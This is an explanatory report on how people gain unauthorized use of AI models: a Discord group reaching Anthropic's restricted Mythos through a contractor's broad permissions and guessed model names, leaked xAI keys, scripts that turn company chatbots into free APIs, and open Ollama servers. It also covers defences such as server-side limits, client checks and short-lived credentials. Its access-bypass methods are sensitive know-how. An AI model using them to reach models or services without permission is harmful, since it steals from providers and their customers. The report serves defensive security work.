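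Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted its release. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company did so because, in its tests, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working programs to exploit them. Engineers with no formal security training set it to work overnight and had finished exploits in the morning. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

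Some of this may be salesmanship. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, calling it "fear-based marketing". However, Mozilla said it used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, so the ability seems real even if Anthropic exaggerated it.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at these roughly fifty organisations probably had access. Suppose 3,000 people had it, and each had a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in during a year. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one person would do so would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

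### Two weeks of unauthorised use

The first known leak apparently happened on the day of the announcement. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since 7 April. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes a long passage of the report. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord, where members looked for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that searched public sites such as GitHub.

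The group relied on someone who had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and software for that purpose. It guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. Bloomberg's source said the breach at Mercor, an AI startup affected by the LiteLLM attack, had exposed details of this format.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* makes the same connection to LiteLLM. The LiteLLM attackers were after credentials two weeks before the Mythos announcement, but this group benefited from knowing Anthropic's naming format, and Mercor could not undo that by replacing stolen keys.

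Bloomberg's source asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. In the passage on Slashdot, the source seems to be the same contract worker whose permissions the group used. That person would know how the group got in, but would also have a strong reason to make the episode sound harmless. The evidence is better for some parts of the story than for others:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The group could use Mythos when Bloomberg reported on it | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
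| It had used Mythos since 7 April | The anonymous source |
| It combined a contractor's permissions with a guessed location | The anonymous source |
| It ran no prompts related to cybersecurity | The anonymous source |
| It could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models | The anonymous source |
| The access came through a contractor's systems | The anonymous source; Anthropic said it was investigating a report of this |
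| The access did not affect Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic, which said it had found no evidence of any effect |

The source said that the group was curious about new models and did not want to cause havoc. It chose tasks such as building simple websites to avoid Anthropic's attention. This makes the claim about cybersecurity prompts somewhat easier to believe, because avoiding them helped the group stay unnoticed. It may also explain how the access could last for two weeks. Monitoring for dangerous requests would not flag a simple website, so Anthropic would have had to notice that the users were unauthorized.

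Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. Lindner argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had, but he offered no evidence. In June, a similar suspicion surfaced about a later model, Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor, whose anonymous source said the US government had restricted the model partly because it suspected a China-linked group of using it. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, and nothing connects it to the Discord group.

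A developer may know little about its users. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the government told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

### Two xAI keys on GitHub

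The Mythos group needed an insider and a guess, but in 2025 anyone who found the right GitHub page could have used private models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People with xAI keys had twice published their keys there by accident. KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, reported the first leak in May (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025) and the second in July (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

| | First key | Second key |
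|---|---|---|
| Who published it | A member of xAI's technical staff | An employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) |
| Models it reached | At least 60 private or fine-tuned models | At least 52 models, with no count of how many were private |
| First known date | 2 March 2025, when an automated alert went to the employee | 13 July 2025, when the code appeared on GitHub |
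| Last date known to work | 30 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 |

The first key therefore worked for at least 59 days after the security company GitGuardian had warned the person who leaked it. On 30 April, GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly, and xAI told it to file the report through a bug bounty programme. A few hours later, the code disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity's article doesn't say whether or when xAI revoked the key.

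Philippe Caturegli of the consultancy Seralys emailed the DOGE employee about the second key. The employee soon removed the code, but Caturegli said the key still worked. If xAI had revoked the key first, the page could have stayed up without giving anyone access.

GitGuardian and Caturegli, who works for a different company, both helped expose each leak. xAI did not comment on the first leak, and neither article reports that a criminal used a key. The July article calls the first leaker another DOGE employee, but the May article, which is about that leak, says the person was on xAI's staff and is probably right.

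Some of the xAI models accessible with the first key appeared to have been fine-tuned on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. Caturegli saw no sign that the key gave access to user data, but he warned that such models might reveal details of the companies' internal work. A content filter would do little to prevent this, because an ordinary question about a rocket part contains nothing harmful.

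GitGuardian's marketing chief, Carole Winqwist, also said an attacker might alter a model for their own purposes. That would require permission to change models as well as send them prompts, and the article doesn't indicate that the key had that permission.

### What a permission has to cover

In the Mythos case, guessing the location worked only because the system there accepted the contractor's credential. Such a system has to authenticate the caller by establishing whose credential it is, then authorise the request by deciding whether that caller may use that model. The group would not have needed to guess if the contractor had been invited to use Mythos, and the guess would have failed if the system had checked the requested model against a list of those the contractor was allowed to use. The source's account therefore suggests that the contractor had permission for evaluation work in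 general, and that this included Mythos.

Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, says the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Fry was commenting as an outsider, but a broad permission would explain both this and how the group could reach the other unreleased models.

The Next Web calls the case as much a failure of vendor security as of Anthropic's control over its model. A vendor can fail to supervise its workers, but Anthropic was responsible for preventing a contractor hired to evaluate other models from accessing Mythos, unless it had left the vendor to set these permissions.

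Keeping a model's address or name secret protects it poorly, because names usually follow a pattern. One of the models that the second key could reach was grok-4-0709, whose name ends in the month and day xAI created it, 9 July 2025. Someone who knew the pattern would have at most 366 endings to consider. Names also leak. Fortune revealed that Mythos existed before Anthropic announced it, after finding details in a publicly accessible database.

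OpenAI takes a safer approach with its restricted cybersecurity models. It lists their exact names on a public help page and tells customers that selecting a model does not grant access to it. For API access, the owner of an approved organisation must enable the restricted functions for a particular project, and requests must use a key from that project. The functions can't be enabled for the default project, where a new customer's experiments are likely to end up. If a developer publishes a key from a project without these functions, whoever finds it can't use them. A permission can also be limited to a single model, possibly within the token itself.

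Unreleased models need these limits more than public ones do. Developers often add filters and abuse monitoring when they prepare a model for the public, so test versions may not have them yet. One of xAI's private models was called "tweet-rejector", which sounds like an internal tool for sorting posts. xAI would have had little reason to train such a tool to refuse dangerous questions from strangers. Neither Bloomberg nor KrebsOnSecurity tested how the models responded to harmful requests, so it is unknown whether these models had weaker safeguards.

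### How OpenAI checks the people it admits

OpenAI restricts certain functions as well as whole models. Its programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue as access to general-purpose models, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red provides models trained for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says this tier needs separate approval.

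Customers on OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier can use its Astra model, but the standard safeguards stay in place. Astra refuses less only under Daybreak Red, although GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna already refuse less under Blue. Astra's more permissive behaviour also depends on a setting in the request. A thief who wanted it would need a Red customer's access, much as an exemption from Azure's filters belongs to the customer who obtained it.

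OpenAI checks individual applicants' identities before it admits them. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, applicants show government identification through the verification company Persona, and OpenAI considers signals such as the health of their device. In its separate verification scheme for API customers, OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for someone to verify multiple accounts for other people.

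An identity check does not stop a thief from taking over the account later, so OpenAI also tightened the login. It did this in stages during 2026:

- In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys. Individual members using the most capable and permissive cyber models had to turn it on from 1 June.
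- Biometric Update later reported that individual members would need a passkey stored on a physical device from 1 September.
- By November, OpenAI's help page gave existing individual users a deadline of 1 October and no longer counted a passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager.

A passkey is a private key that signs a login request without leaving the place where it is stored, so a fake login page can't collect it as it would a password. Password managers can copy passkeys between devices, which is convenient but gives a thief more places to steal them from. The physical keys OpenAI accepts never release the passkey, and they provide proof of their model when the user registers them.

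The setting also guards against the usual ways of bypassing a strong login. It shortens sessions and disables account recovery by email or text message, since a thief may control the victim's inbox or phone number. A user who loses every key has to use a recovery key saved in advance and wait 48 hours. If the recovery keys are lost too, the user may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the setting.

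In April, OpenAI let organisations declare that their own login systems resisted phishing instead of enrolling each member. This is practical for a large company, but OpenAI has to rely on the declaration being true and on the company quickly removing access for people who leave.

OpenAI says it does not expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and relies on other safeguards too. On its help page, the company apologises for a technical fault in the verification process, after which it removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

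Even if they worked perfectly, these checks would probably not have stopped the Mythos group. Its contractor was presumably a real person with permission, who could have passed an identity check and logged in with a physical key. Verifying the contractor's identity would have made them easier to trace and might have discouraged sharing, but they could still have typed in prompts for friends.

A physical key would not have protected xAI either, because a program that presents an API key doesn't go through a login page. Daybreak still has this gap, since an approved organisation's programs can reach the restricted functions with an ordinary project key. For GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised models, OpenAI also requires requests to come from a network address on an approved list. A stranger who found a key for that model on GitHub could use it only by sending requests from the customer's network.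 OpenAI's help page does not mention such a list for GPT-5.6 Cyber, which every organisation with Daybreak Red can use.

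## Access without a stolen key: chatbot back ends and open model servers

Outsiders can also use a model at someone else's expense without a credential. Some write programs that send questions to a company's chatbot, whose server attaches the company's key to each request it passes on. Others find a self-hosted model server that accepts requests from anyone.

### Rules in the browser and rules on the server

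The online shop's chat window sends each question to the shop's back end, the part of the product that runs on the shop's servers. An outsider can watch what their own browser sends there and write a program that sends the same kind of message. Unless the shop checks where messages come from, its back end will answer the program just as it answers the chat window. The shop pays for every answer, even though the outsider never sees its key.

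The outsider's program doesn't run rules that exist only in the web page or in a client program on the user's device. Suppose the page cuts off questions at 300 characters, offers three topics as buttons, and stops after twenty questions a day. The outsider's program can send 30,000 characters on any topic, as often as the back end will answer. The outsider can also leave out the system prompt if the page supplies it, but not if the server adds it, because then the outsider controls only the customer's part of the text.

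Even when a system prompt reaches the model, the model may not follow it. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, rates support chatbots with fixed prompts on the server as less exposed than other AI products. But Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* warns that attackers have learned to get models to ignore such prompts cheaply enough to make reselling the access worthwhile. The most exposed products are playgrounds, pages where developers try out models, because visitors control the prompt and often the choice of model.

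### Chipotle's chatbot as a coding tool

Pepper is a chatbot that takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle. In March 2026, developers noticed that it would also answer complex programming questions and write code. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developer Maksim Soltan then worked out how the chat window communicated with the back end and built an interface that other programs could use without an API key. Rob Dezendorf connected this interface to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max.

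Two controls were missing or too weak. Pepper had already written code for people who used Chipotle's own chat window, so any limit on its topics had failed before anyone bypassed the page. The back end also accepted requests from a program that wasn't Chipotle's. Gizmodo doesn't explain which of Pepper's rules ran in the browser, so it is unclear whether the bypass removed any. A strict topic limit on the server would have made Soltan's interface almost useless to programmers. Checking the client program would have stopped the interface, but people could still have asked for code in Chipotle's chat window.

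Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed Pepper to prevent this use. By then ChipotlAI Max had a following, and its page included an invitation for other developers to do the same to the chatbots of companies such as Lowe's and Home Depot.

One person's coding questions cost a restaurant chain very little, but an organised group can cost much more. On 12 April 2026, traffic to the AI chat on Vercel's documentation pages rose to about ten times its normal volume and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute. Vercel estimates that this rate would have cost over $10,000 a day, or roughly half a cent for each of about 1.9 million requests. Vercel says elsewhere that a single request to an AI agent can cost $2. The chat's requests presumably cost far less because it used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

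To sell this access, attackers use an adapter, a program that gives the victim's chatbot the same interface as a standard OpenAI or Anthropic model. Buyers can then use the chatbot in ordinary coding tools. They log in to the adapter and never go through the victim's login page.

### A count of 513 projects

Many people have published software like Soltan's. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, the first systematic study of the practice, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for such software. They define LLM service freeloading as turning free access meant for a provider's website or client program into an independent API, against the provider's conditions. They counted projects that got free answers through such a website or client, offered an API to other programs, and used the website or client to answer requests to that API.

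The team began by collecting 100 candidates by hand. Two researchers worked through 30 together to agree on rules, then judged the other 70 separately. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.919. This gave them 76 confirmed projects, whose features they used in a wider search:

| Step | Repositories left |
|---|---|
| 24 GitHub searches, without duplicates | 5,181 |
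| Remove lists and tutorials | 5,032 |
| Keep those offering an API in one of three common formats | 1,216 |
| Keep those whose code passes requests to a model and returns the answers | 767 |
| Keep those using a product that offers the model free | 510 |
| Check by hand | 507 |
| Add the first 76, without duplicates | 513 |

An AI coding agent traced the requests through the code, and the researchers checked all 510 projects that passed. They also checked 100 rejected projects and found two that belonged in the dataset. If 2% of the roughly 4,500 rejected projects belonged, the search missed about 90, though a sample of 100 supports only a rough estimate.

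The 513 projects contained 1,588 inference paths, or separate routes through the code from an incoming request to a model and back. These paths led to 64 services. DeepSeek's website was the most common source, with 105 projects, followed by Google's Gemini with 86. On 83.2% of the paths, the software sent requests directly to the product's back end without opening its web page or client program, so browser rules have no effect there. Another 228 paths worked through a real browser, and 38 through the provider's own client program.

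The software could choose or rotate between several accounts on 304 paths, or 19.1%. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, gives each free user 50 credits a month, so someone with twenty accounts could draw on 1,000. Each account would still pass the login check and stay within its allowance.

These percentages describe the projects' code, and the study doesn't measure how many requests each project sent. One busy project could send more than the other 512 combined. Most of the projects seem to have few users. Half had no more than one star, which GitHub users give to projects they like, while ten projects had 89% of all the stars. Of 199 projects that Hou and colleagues followed for three months after the month they were created, 110 received no further changes.

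The study also found that 93% of the repositories dated from 2026. This suggests rapid growth but probably exaggerates it, because 283 of the 513 contained code changes older than the repository itself, so some must be copies or continuations of earlier work. The researchers traced what the code was written to do and don't report sending requests through it, so some of the projects may no longer work. Pepper, for example, is on the study's list of services, although Chipotle had reportedly closed that route months earlier.

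Hou and colleagues left out projects that rely only on paid subscriptions, developer APIs or models on the user's own machine. They could not find private code, projects outside GitHub, or APIs in unusual formats. Their count therefore provides very little information about commercial resellers, who have no reason to publish their software, and none about how often people use stolen API keys.

### Breaking the terms and stealing access

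Most providers forbid at least part of what this software does. Hou and colleagues found usable terms for 62 of the 64 services, and 58 of these prohibited outright at least one of the practices below. The table also includes conditional bans, such as a rule that forbids commercial resale but allows free sharing.

| Practice | Services that restrict it, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Automated access | 57 |
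| Passing the service on to others | 50 |
| Getting around usage limits | 49 |
| Sharing an account | 48 |
| Using several accounts or claiming free offers repeatedly | 35 |

Someone can break these terms without stealing anything. A person who runs such a program at home, with their own free account and within its allowance, may be breaking a rule against automated access, but they have not taken another person's credential, and no other customer gets a bill. An operator who opens hundreds of accounts to collect free credits and sells the access costs the provider money and may be committing fraud. An operator who loads other people's stolen session tokens into the program is using it to steal access. The same code can serve all three people, which is why the researchers avoid attributing malicious intent to its developers. Their count may also include projects that break no rule, because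 they selected projects on technical criteria and four services did not outright ban any of the five practices.

The lawyers Gizmodo interviewed about ChipotlAI Max thought using the chatbot probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law Microsoft invoked against Storm-2139. Pepper was free and open to the public, and nobody guessed a password. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, compared it to taking too many free samples of cheese. Chipotle might sue under its terms of use, which bar people from altering its services except as needed for their intended purpose, but the law professor Yafit Lev-Aritz said damages would be hard to quantify.

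Lev-Aritz saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's public instructions for copying the method, because they could help a company prove intent. The comparison with free samples also weakens as the cost rises. A court might view the attackers Vercel describes differently, because they hide behind thousands of network addresses and sell what they take.

### Protecting a chatbot's back end

The shop should enforce every important rule on its server and use the page only to help customers follow those rules. If a question is too long, the page can warn the customer, but the server must also reject it. The server should choose the model, add the system prompt, and ignore any attempt by the client to change either. It can also limit the length of answers, since a customer asking about a parcel rarely needs more than 150 words, while a programmer who wants a working application needs thousands.

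Quotas for each user also belong on the server. They work best when customers log in, because the shop can then count questions by account. Without a login, the shop may only be able to count by network address, and Vercel's attackers sent their traffic through many home internet connections. If they had spread 1,300 requests a minute over a hypothetical 1,000 addresses, each address would have sent about one a minute, no faster than a person types. The shop can also limit total questions from visitors who aren't logged in. That caps the bill, but an attacker who uses up the limit also shuts out real customers.

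Requiring a login helps less when accounts are free and easy to create. Fortune (2026) reports that free-trial abuse is becoming so common that AI startups may soon be unable to afford offering trials. Unlike a trial of ordinary software, an AI trial includes computing time that a fraudster can sell. Hou and colleagues advise providers to look for coordinated groups of accounts that use up their allowances. A provider could also withhold the free allowance until a new customer verifies a payment card, though this would deter some honest users.

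Client verification tries to determine whether a request came from a person using the company's own page. Vercel's product for this, BotID, runs a hidden test in the page, and the server checks the result before it calls the model. Vercel says BotID blocked more than 10,000 automated requests in the first minutes of the April attack, and that traffic returned to normal within a day. Vercel doesn't report how many genuine readers BotID blocked by mistake.

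Vercel recommends checking every request instead of only once at the start of a visit. Its figures help show why. It suggests that resellers might charge 5% to 10% of the official price, so a stolen request worth half a cent would bring in at most a twentieth of a cent. Suppose getting past the check costs the attacker a tenth of a cent. That cost is negligible per request if one success allows 10,000 requests, but if the attacker has to pass a new check for each request, they spend at least twice what the buyer pays.

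The same check would not protect a product whose requests cost $2 each, because a reseller could charge 10 to 20 cents for them. Vercel claims that defeating a check on every request isn't worthwhile even for an expensive model, but this depends on how hard the check is to defeat. The 228 paths that work through a real browser suggest that some developers can already look more like a person. The shop therefore also needs quotas and limits on answers, so that a request that gets past the check is worth little.

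### Model servers that accept anyone

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machine has to set up access control itself, because there is no provider to issue it a key. Many people use Ollama, a free program that downloads such models and answers requests from other software, but its API has no built-in authentication. This does little harm in a normal installation, which accepts requests only from the same machine. But the official version for Docker, a system for running packaged software, accepts requests from any network the machine is connected to if the user follows the standard instructions. Online tutorials often tell people to open a normal installation in the same way so they can use it from another device. If the machine has a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can then use the model.

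Two studies have tried to count such servers:

| | 2025 survey | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 15 tools, including Ollama | Ollama only |
| Source | A search index of devices on the internet, on 20 April 2025 | The researchers' own daily scans, February 2025 to February 2026 |
| What it counts | Index entries | Distinct network addresses |
| Result | 320,102 entries, of which 155,423 were Ollama | 152,137 addresses over the year, with 16,059 on the last day |

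In their 2025 survey, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues tested random samples of entries for most of the tools by sending requests without a credential. The samples gave a margin of error of about five percentage points. Of 384 Ollama entries, 309 (80.47%) responded to at least one request, and 220 responded to requests for text. Only 2 of 381 entries for Open WebUI, a web interface for models, responded at all. The survey's total of 320,102 therefore includes many services that required a login or did not offer a usable API.

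Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the public internet daily for a year, missing only three days. They asked each server for its version and its list of models, but never sent it a prompt. The number of open servers grew from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last, with a peak of 16,821 on 25 April 2025.

That peak came five days after the 2025 survey, which found more than nine times as many Ollama entries. Outdated entries can explain only part of the gap, because four in five of the sampled entries responded. Duplicates may explain more of it. In one case, 6,206 of the survey's entries for various tools led to just two network addresses. The daily scans are probably the better guide to how many Ollama servers are open at one time, although they missed servers with unusual configurations.

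Open servers typically stay at one address only briefly. In the 2026 study, half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, 26.4% on only one day, and 10.3% on at least 90. About 775 new addresses appeared each day, and almost as many disappeared. Some of this turnover must come from servers that got a new address after a restart, so the yearly total overstates the number of machines.

Many open servers would be of little use to a reseller with only the models they already have. The most common model in the study, smollm2:135m, is small enough (271 megabytes) to run on almost any computer. By January 2026, about 6,400 servers a day had it. However, Ollama's open interface also lets a stranger install other models, so a server's value to an attacker depends more on its hardware than on the models its owner installed.

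### What strangers do with open servers

Security companies study attackers with honeypots, decoy servers that look carelessly configured and record what visitors do. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report that honeypots run by their employer, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. In the operation they describe, one group of machines scanned the internet for open AI servers, another tested the servers within about two to eight hours, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%.

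A longer version of the report by Cohen and Fogel attributes the 35,000 sessions to multiple attackers over 40 days, not to this operation alone. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. An attacker who reaches one of these servers may get access to the company's data as well as its computing power. Each session was a visit to a decoy, and many may have been brief tests, so the count is evidence that attackers are looking for open servers but doesn't measure how much they steal.

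Pillar's evidence that the marketplace sold access from open servers is mainly the timing of the tests and the links it found between the machines. An Ollama server could supply only open-weight models, so the marketplace must have had other sources if it really sold commercial ones. Cohen and Fogel say attackers also looked for customer-support chatbots without a login or a rate limit. These chatbots often run on commercial models, so the marketplace may have sold access from both chatbot back ends and open servers.

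In a June 2026 case, the attacker wanted a model for their own use. Sysdig saw them connect an automated attack tool to a model server that Sysdig could monitor. The first session began on 12 June from an address in Hyderabad, India, and lasted about eight and a half hours. The tool connected again two days later from other addresses. The CyberWire's *Who let the AI hack?* (2026) reports that the tool used an open Ollama server to identify software, look for vulnerabilities, write exploits and extract credentials. The tool's developer was still working on it.

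As with MONST3R-AI, the owner of the open server would see only the prompts, and the target would see only the traffic from the tool. Sysdig learned how the tool worked because it could read what reached the model. In an earlier case, in May, an attacker's AI agent used a model hosted elsewhere, so Sysdig could see only what the agent did.

Someone had tried this before Sysdig's attacker. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes how, on 19 March 2026, a person connected an open Ollama server to HexStrike AI, a package of more than 150 security tools. In another attempt, an attacker with a real target kept telling the model to try again, but Zenity's sensors blocked it. Both companies' cases show people preparing or attempting attacks with open servers, but no successful break-ins.

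These servers appeal to attackers not only because they save money but also because self-hosted servers often have no provider-side filter. Unless the owner has added a filter, the model's refusals may be the only safety check. A stranger who can install models on the server can weaken even that check by choosing one altered to refuse less.

The owner may also be slow to notice. A stolen API key usually produces a larger bill, but a company that rents a server for a fixed monthly price pays the same whether the model is idle or busy. Slower answers might be the only sign that a stranger is using it.

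### Closing an open server

The most reliable fix is to let the server accept requests only from its own machine or a private network. A developer working from home can connect through a company VPN, which extends the private network to approved devices. If the server has to be reachable from the internet, Xu and colleagues recommend a reverse proxy that requires a login and encrypts the connection. The owner must then also block direct access to the model server, because attackers could otherwise bypass the proxy.

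A fully updated Ollama server still accepts requests from anyone if its owner leaves it open. Updates do fix other flaws that might let an attacker take over the machine, but few owners install them. For five security flaws in the 2026 study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses with vulnerable versions had upgraded by the end of the year.

Owners who don't update their software may not read warnings either, and a warning sent to the user of an address may arrive after the server has moved. Xu and colleagues therefore expect more from software developers and hosting companies. Ten hosting companies accounted for 46.69% of what the scans observed, with each address weighted by the number of days it appeared. Those companies could scan their own networks continually and alert customers as soon as a server becomes reachable from outside.

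Ollama's developers could go further and make the program refuse outside connections until the owner sets up authentication. This would break some existing installations and add a step for people who only want to use a model on their home network. But it would protect people who copy a command from a tutorial without knowing it opens their server to the internet.

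## Short-lived credentials and the handling of secrets

Many of the thefts described so far began with a fixed key that someone had left in code, a log or a settings file. A company can limit the damage by giving its programs credentials that expire within hours. It will usually still have some fixed keys, which it has to keep away from most people, programs and AI agents.

### How many keys leak

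In 2025, developers added 28.65 million new secrets, such as passwords and API keys, to public code on GitHub, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than in 2024, and 113,000 of those were DeepSeek keys.

GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, and its counts depend on what those tools can recognise. It added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, so part of the 81% rise may come from keys it would have missed or labelled differently a year earlier.

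The growth of the total is also uncertain. GitGuardian reports a rise of 34% from a 2024 total it now puts at about 21 million. But *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites 23,770,171 from GitGuardian's previous report, which would make the rise only about 21%. GitGuardian presumably recounted the earlier year. Either way, the number of secrets grew more slowly than the number of public commits (saved changes to code), which rose by 43%. The average commit therefore contained slightly fewer secrets, and the total rose because people published much more code.

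Kenney and colleagues also point out that detecting a secret doesn't establish that it worked or that anyone misused it. GitGuardian tested 24,008 secrets from settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to other services, and 2,117 (8.8%) worked. If the same share of the AI keys worked, thieves could have used about 112,000 of them, though the true share may be quite different.

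Valid secrets tend to stay valid for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets in January 2026 that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked.

### How keys get into code, apps and training data

Developers often paste a key into a program to try something out, then publish the program with the key still in it. GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2% of the 2025 commits that developers made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Commit length may explain the difference, since the Claude Code commits were about twice as long for much of the year and may have contained a similar number of secrets per line. By December the two leak rates were nearly equal.

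Setup instructions cause some of the leaks. Popular guides to MCP tell developers to put keys directly in a settings file, which they may then publish with the rest of the project. Security organisations also expose credentials by mistake. In May 2026, Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had kept a public GitHub repository with credentials for several highly privileged accounts in Amazon's government cloud.

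Secrets are even more common in private code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who may not be typical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers are less careful with code they don't expect outsiders to see.

A key inside a phone app is as exposed as one in a web page, because every user has a copy of the app and can search it. For iPhone and Mac apps without a server, Anthropic's *Authentication* describes a method based on Apple's App Attest service. Each installation proves that it is an unmodified copy of the company's app and receives a token that lasts one hour. The company doesn't have to put a key in the app, but its application guardrails have to run on the user's device, where they depend on Apple's check that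 nobody has altered the app.

Keys can also enter a model's training data through public code or through private code that a company has collected. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models can reproduce some of them. Once a key is in the training data, its owner has to revoke it, because deleting the original file no longer helps.

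### Exchanging an identity for a token

Workload identity federation lets a program use a model without storing an API key. The program proves where it runs and receives a short-lived token in exchange. The cloud platform already has a record of the programs it runs, so it can confirm a program's identity without a password.

Suppose the online shop's chatbot runs on Google Cloud and uses a Claude model directly from Anthropic. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, it would get access like this:

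1. An administrator at the shop tells Anthropic to trust statements signed by Google. The administrator also writes a rule that lets the chatbot act as a particular service account, an identity for programs that has no password.
2. The chatbot asks Google's platform for an identity token. This is a signed statement that names its issuer (Google), its audience (the service that should accept it) and its subject (the chatbot's identity on Google Cloud).
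3. The chatbot sends this statement to Anthropic and specifies which rule it wants to use.
4. Anthropic verifies the signature with Google's public keys and checks that the issuer, audience and subject satisfy the rule.
5. If they do, Anthropic returns an access token for the service account. The chatbot sends this token with each request to the model.
6. Shortly before the access token expires, the chatbot repeats the exchange with a new statement from Google.

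The issuer check rejects statements signed by anyone but Google. If the chatbot sends a statement to another service, the audience check stops that service from presenting it to Anthropic as its own. The subject check matters most, because Google signs statements for all its customers' programs. If the shop's rule checked only the issuer, any of those customers could get a token at the shop's expense. Anthropic requires every rule to include at least one condition on the subject or on other details in the statement.

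A rule can still be too broad. OpenAI, which offers a similar exchange, gives the example of an automated build job on GitHub. A condition that accepts any job from a certain repository would, by itself, also accept a job running an experimental version of the code that nobody had reviewed, so another condition limits access to the main version. OpenAI recommends exact matches over broad patterns for this reason.

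With federation, the shop's security depends less on keeping a string secret and more on controlling who can change the trusted program. Anyone who can edit the main version of the code can add a step that requests a token, much as the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October added build steps that extracted other credentials.

### What four providers offer

The main providers now all offer temporary credentials, but they differ in how long these last and in whether a company can ban fixed keys. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* sets a limit of one hour. Anthropic allows up to 24 hours and defaults to one hour, although its setup wizard suggests ten minutes.

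*API keys*, from AWS (Amazon's cloud division), describes a short-term key for Bedrock that a program generates from its existing session with Amazon. The key lasts as long as the session, up to 12 hours. On Azure, a program signs in through Entra ID and receives a token that lasts 75 minutes by default, according to GitGuardian's *Azure Entra Access Token*. *Lifetime Validation Expired*, a forum post that quotes Microsoft's documentation, explains that this is an average. Microsoft picks a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes so that programs don't all renew their tokens at once.

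| Provider | Lifetime of the temporary credential | What it allows | Control over fixed keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 minute to 24 hours, 1 hour by default | By default, the same access as an API key for one workspace | An organisation can set a maximum lifetime for new keys |
| OpenAI | At most 1 hour | The service account's access, which the customer can narrow further | No general switch described |
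| AWS (Bedrock) | At most 12 hours | The permissions of the identity that generated it, for Bedrock only and in one region | Policies can block long-term keys or limit their age |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 60 to 90 minutes by default | The roles that the customer gave the identity | The customer can switch keys off for one resource or a whole subscription |

The time left on the program's identity token also limits how long the access token lasts. OpenAI's access token expires no later than the identity token, while Anthropic's can last up to twice the identity token's remaining time. If the shop sets a one-hour lifetime but the chatbot presents an identity token with ten minutes left, Anthropic's access token lasts 20 minutes.

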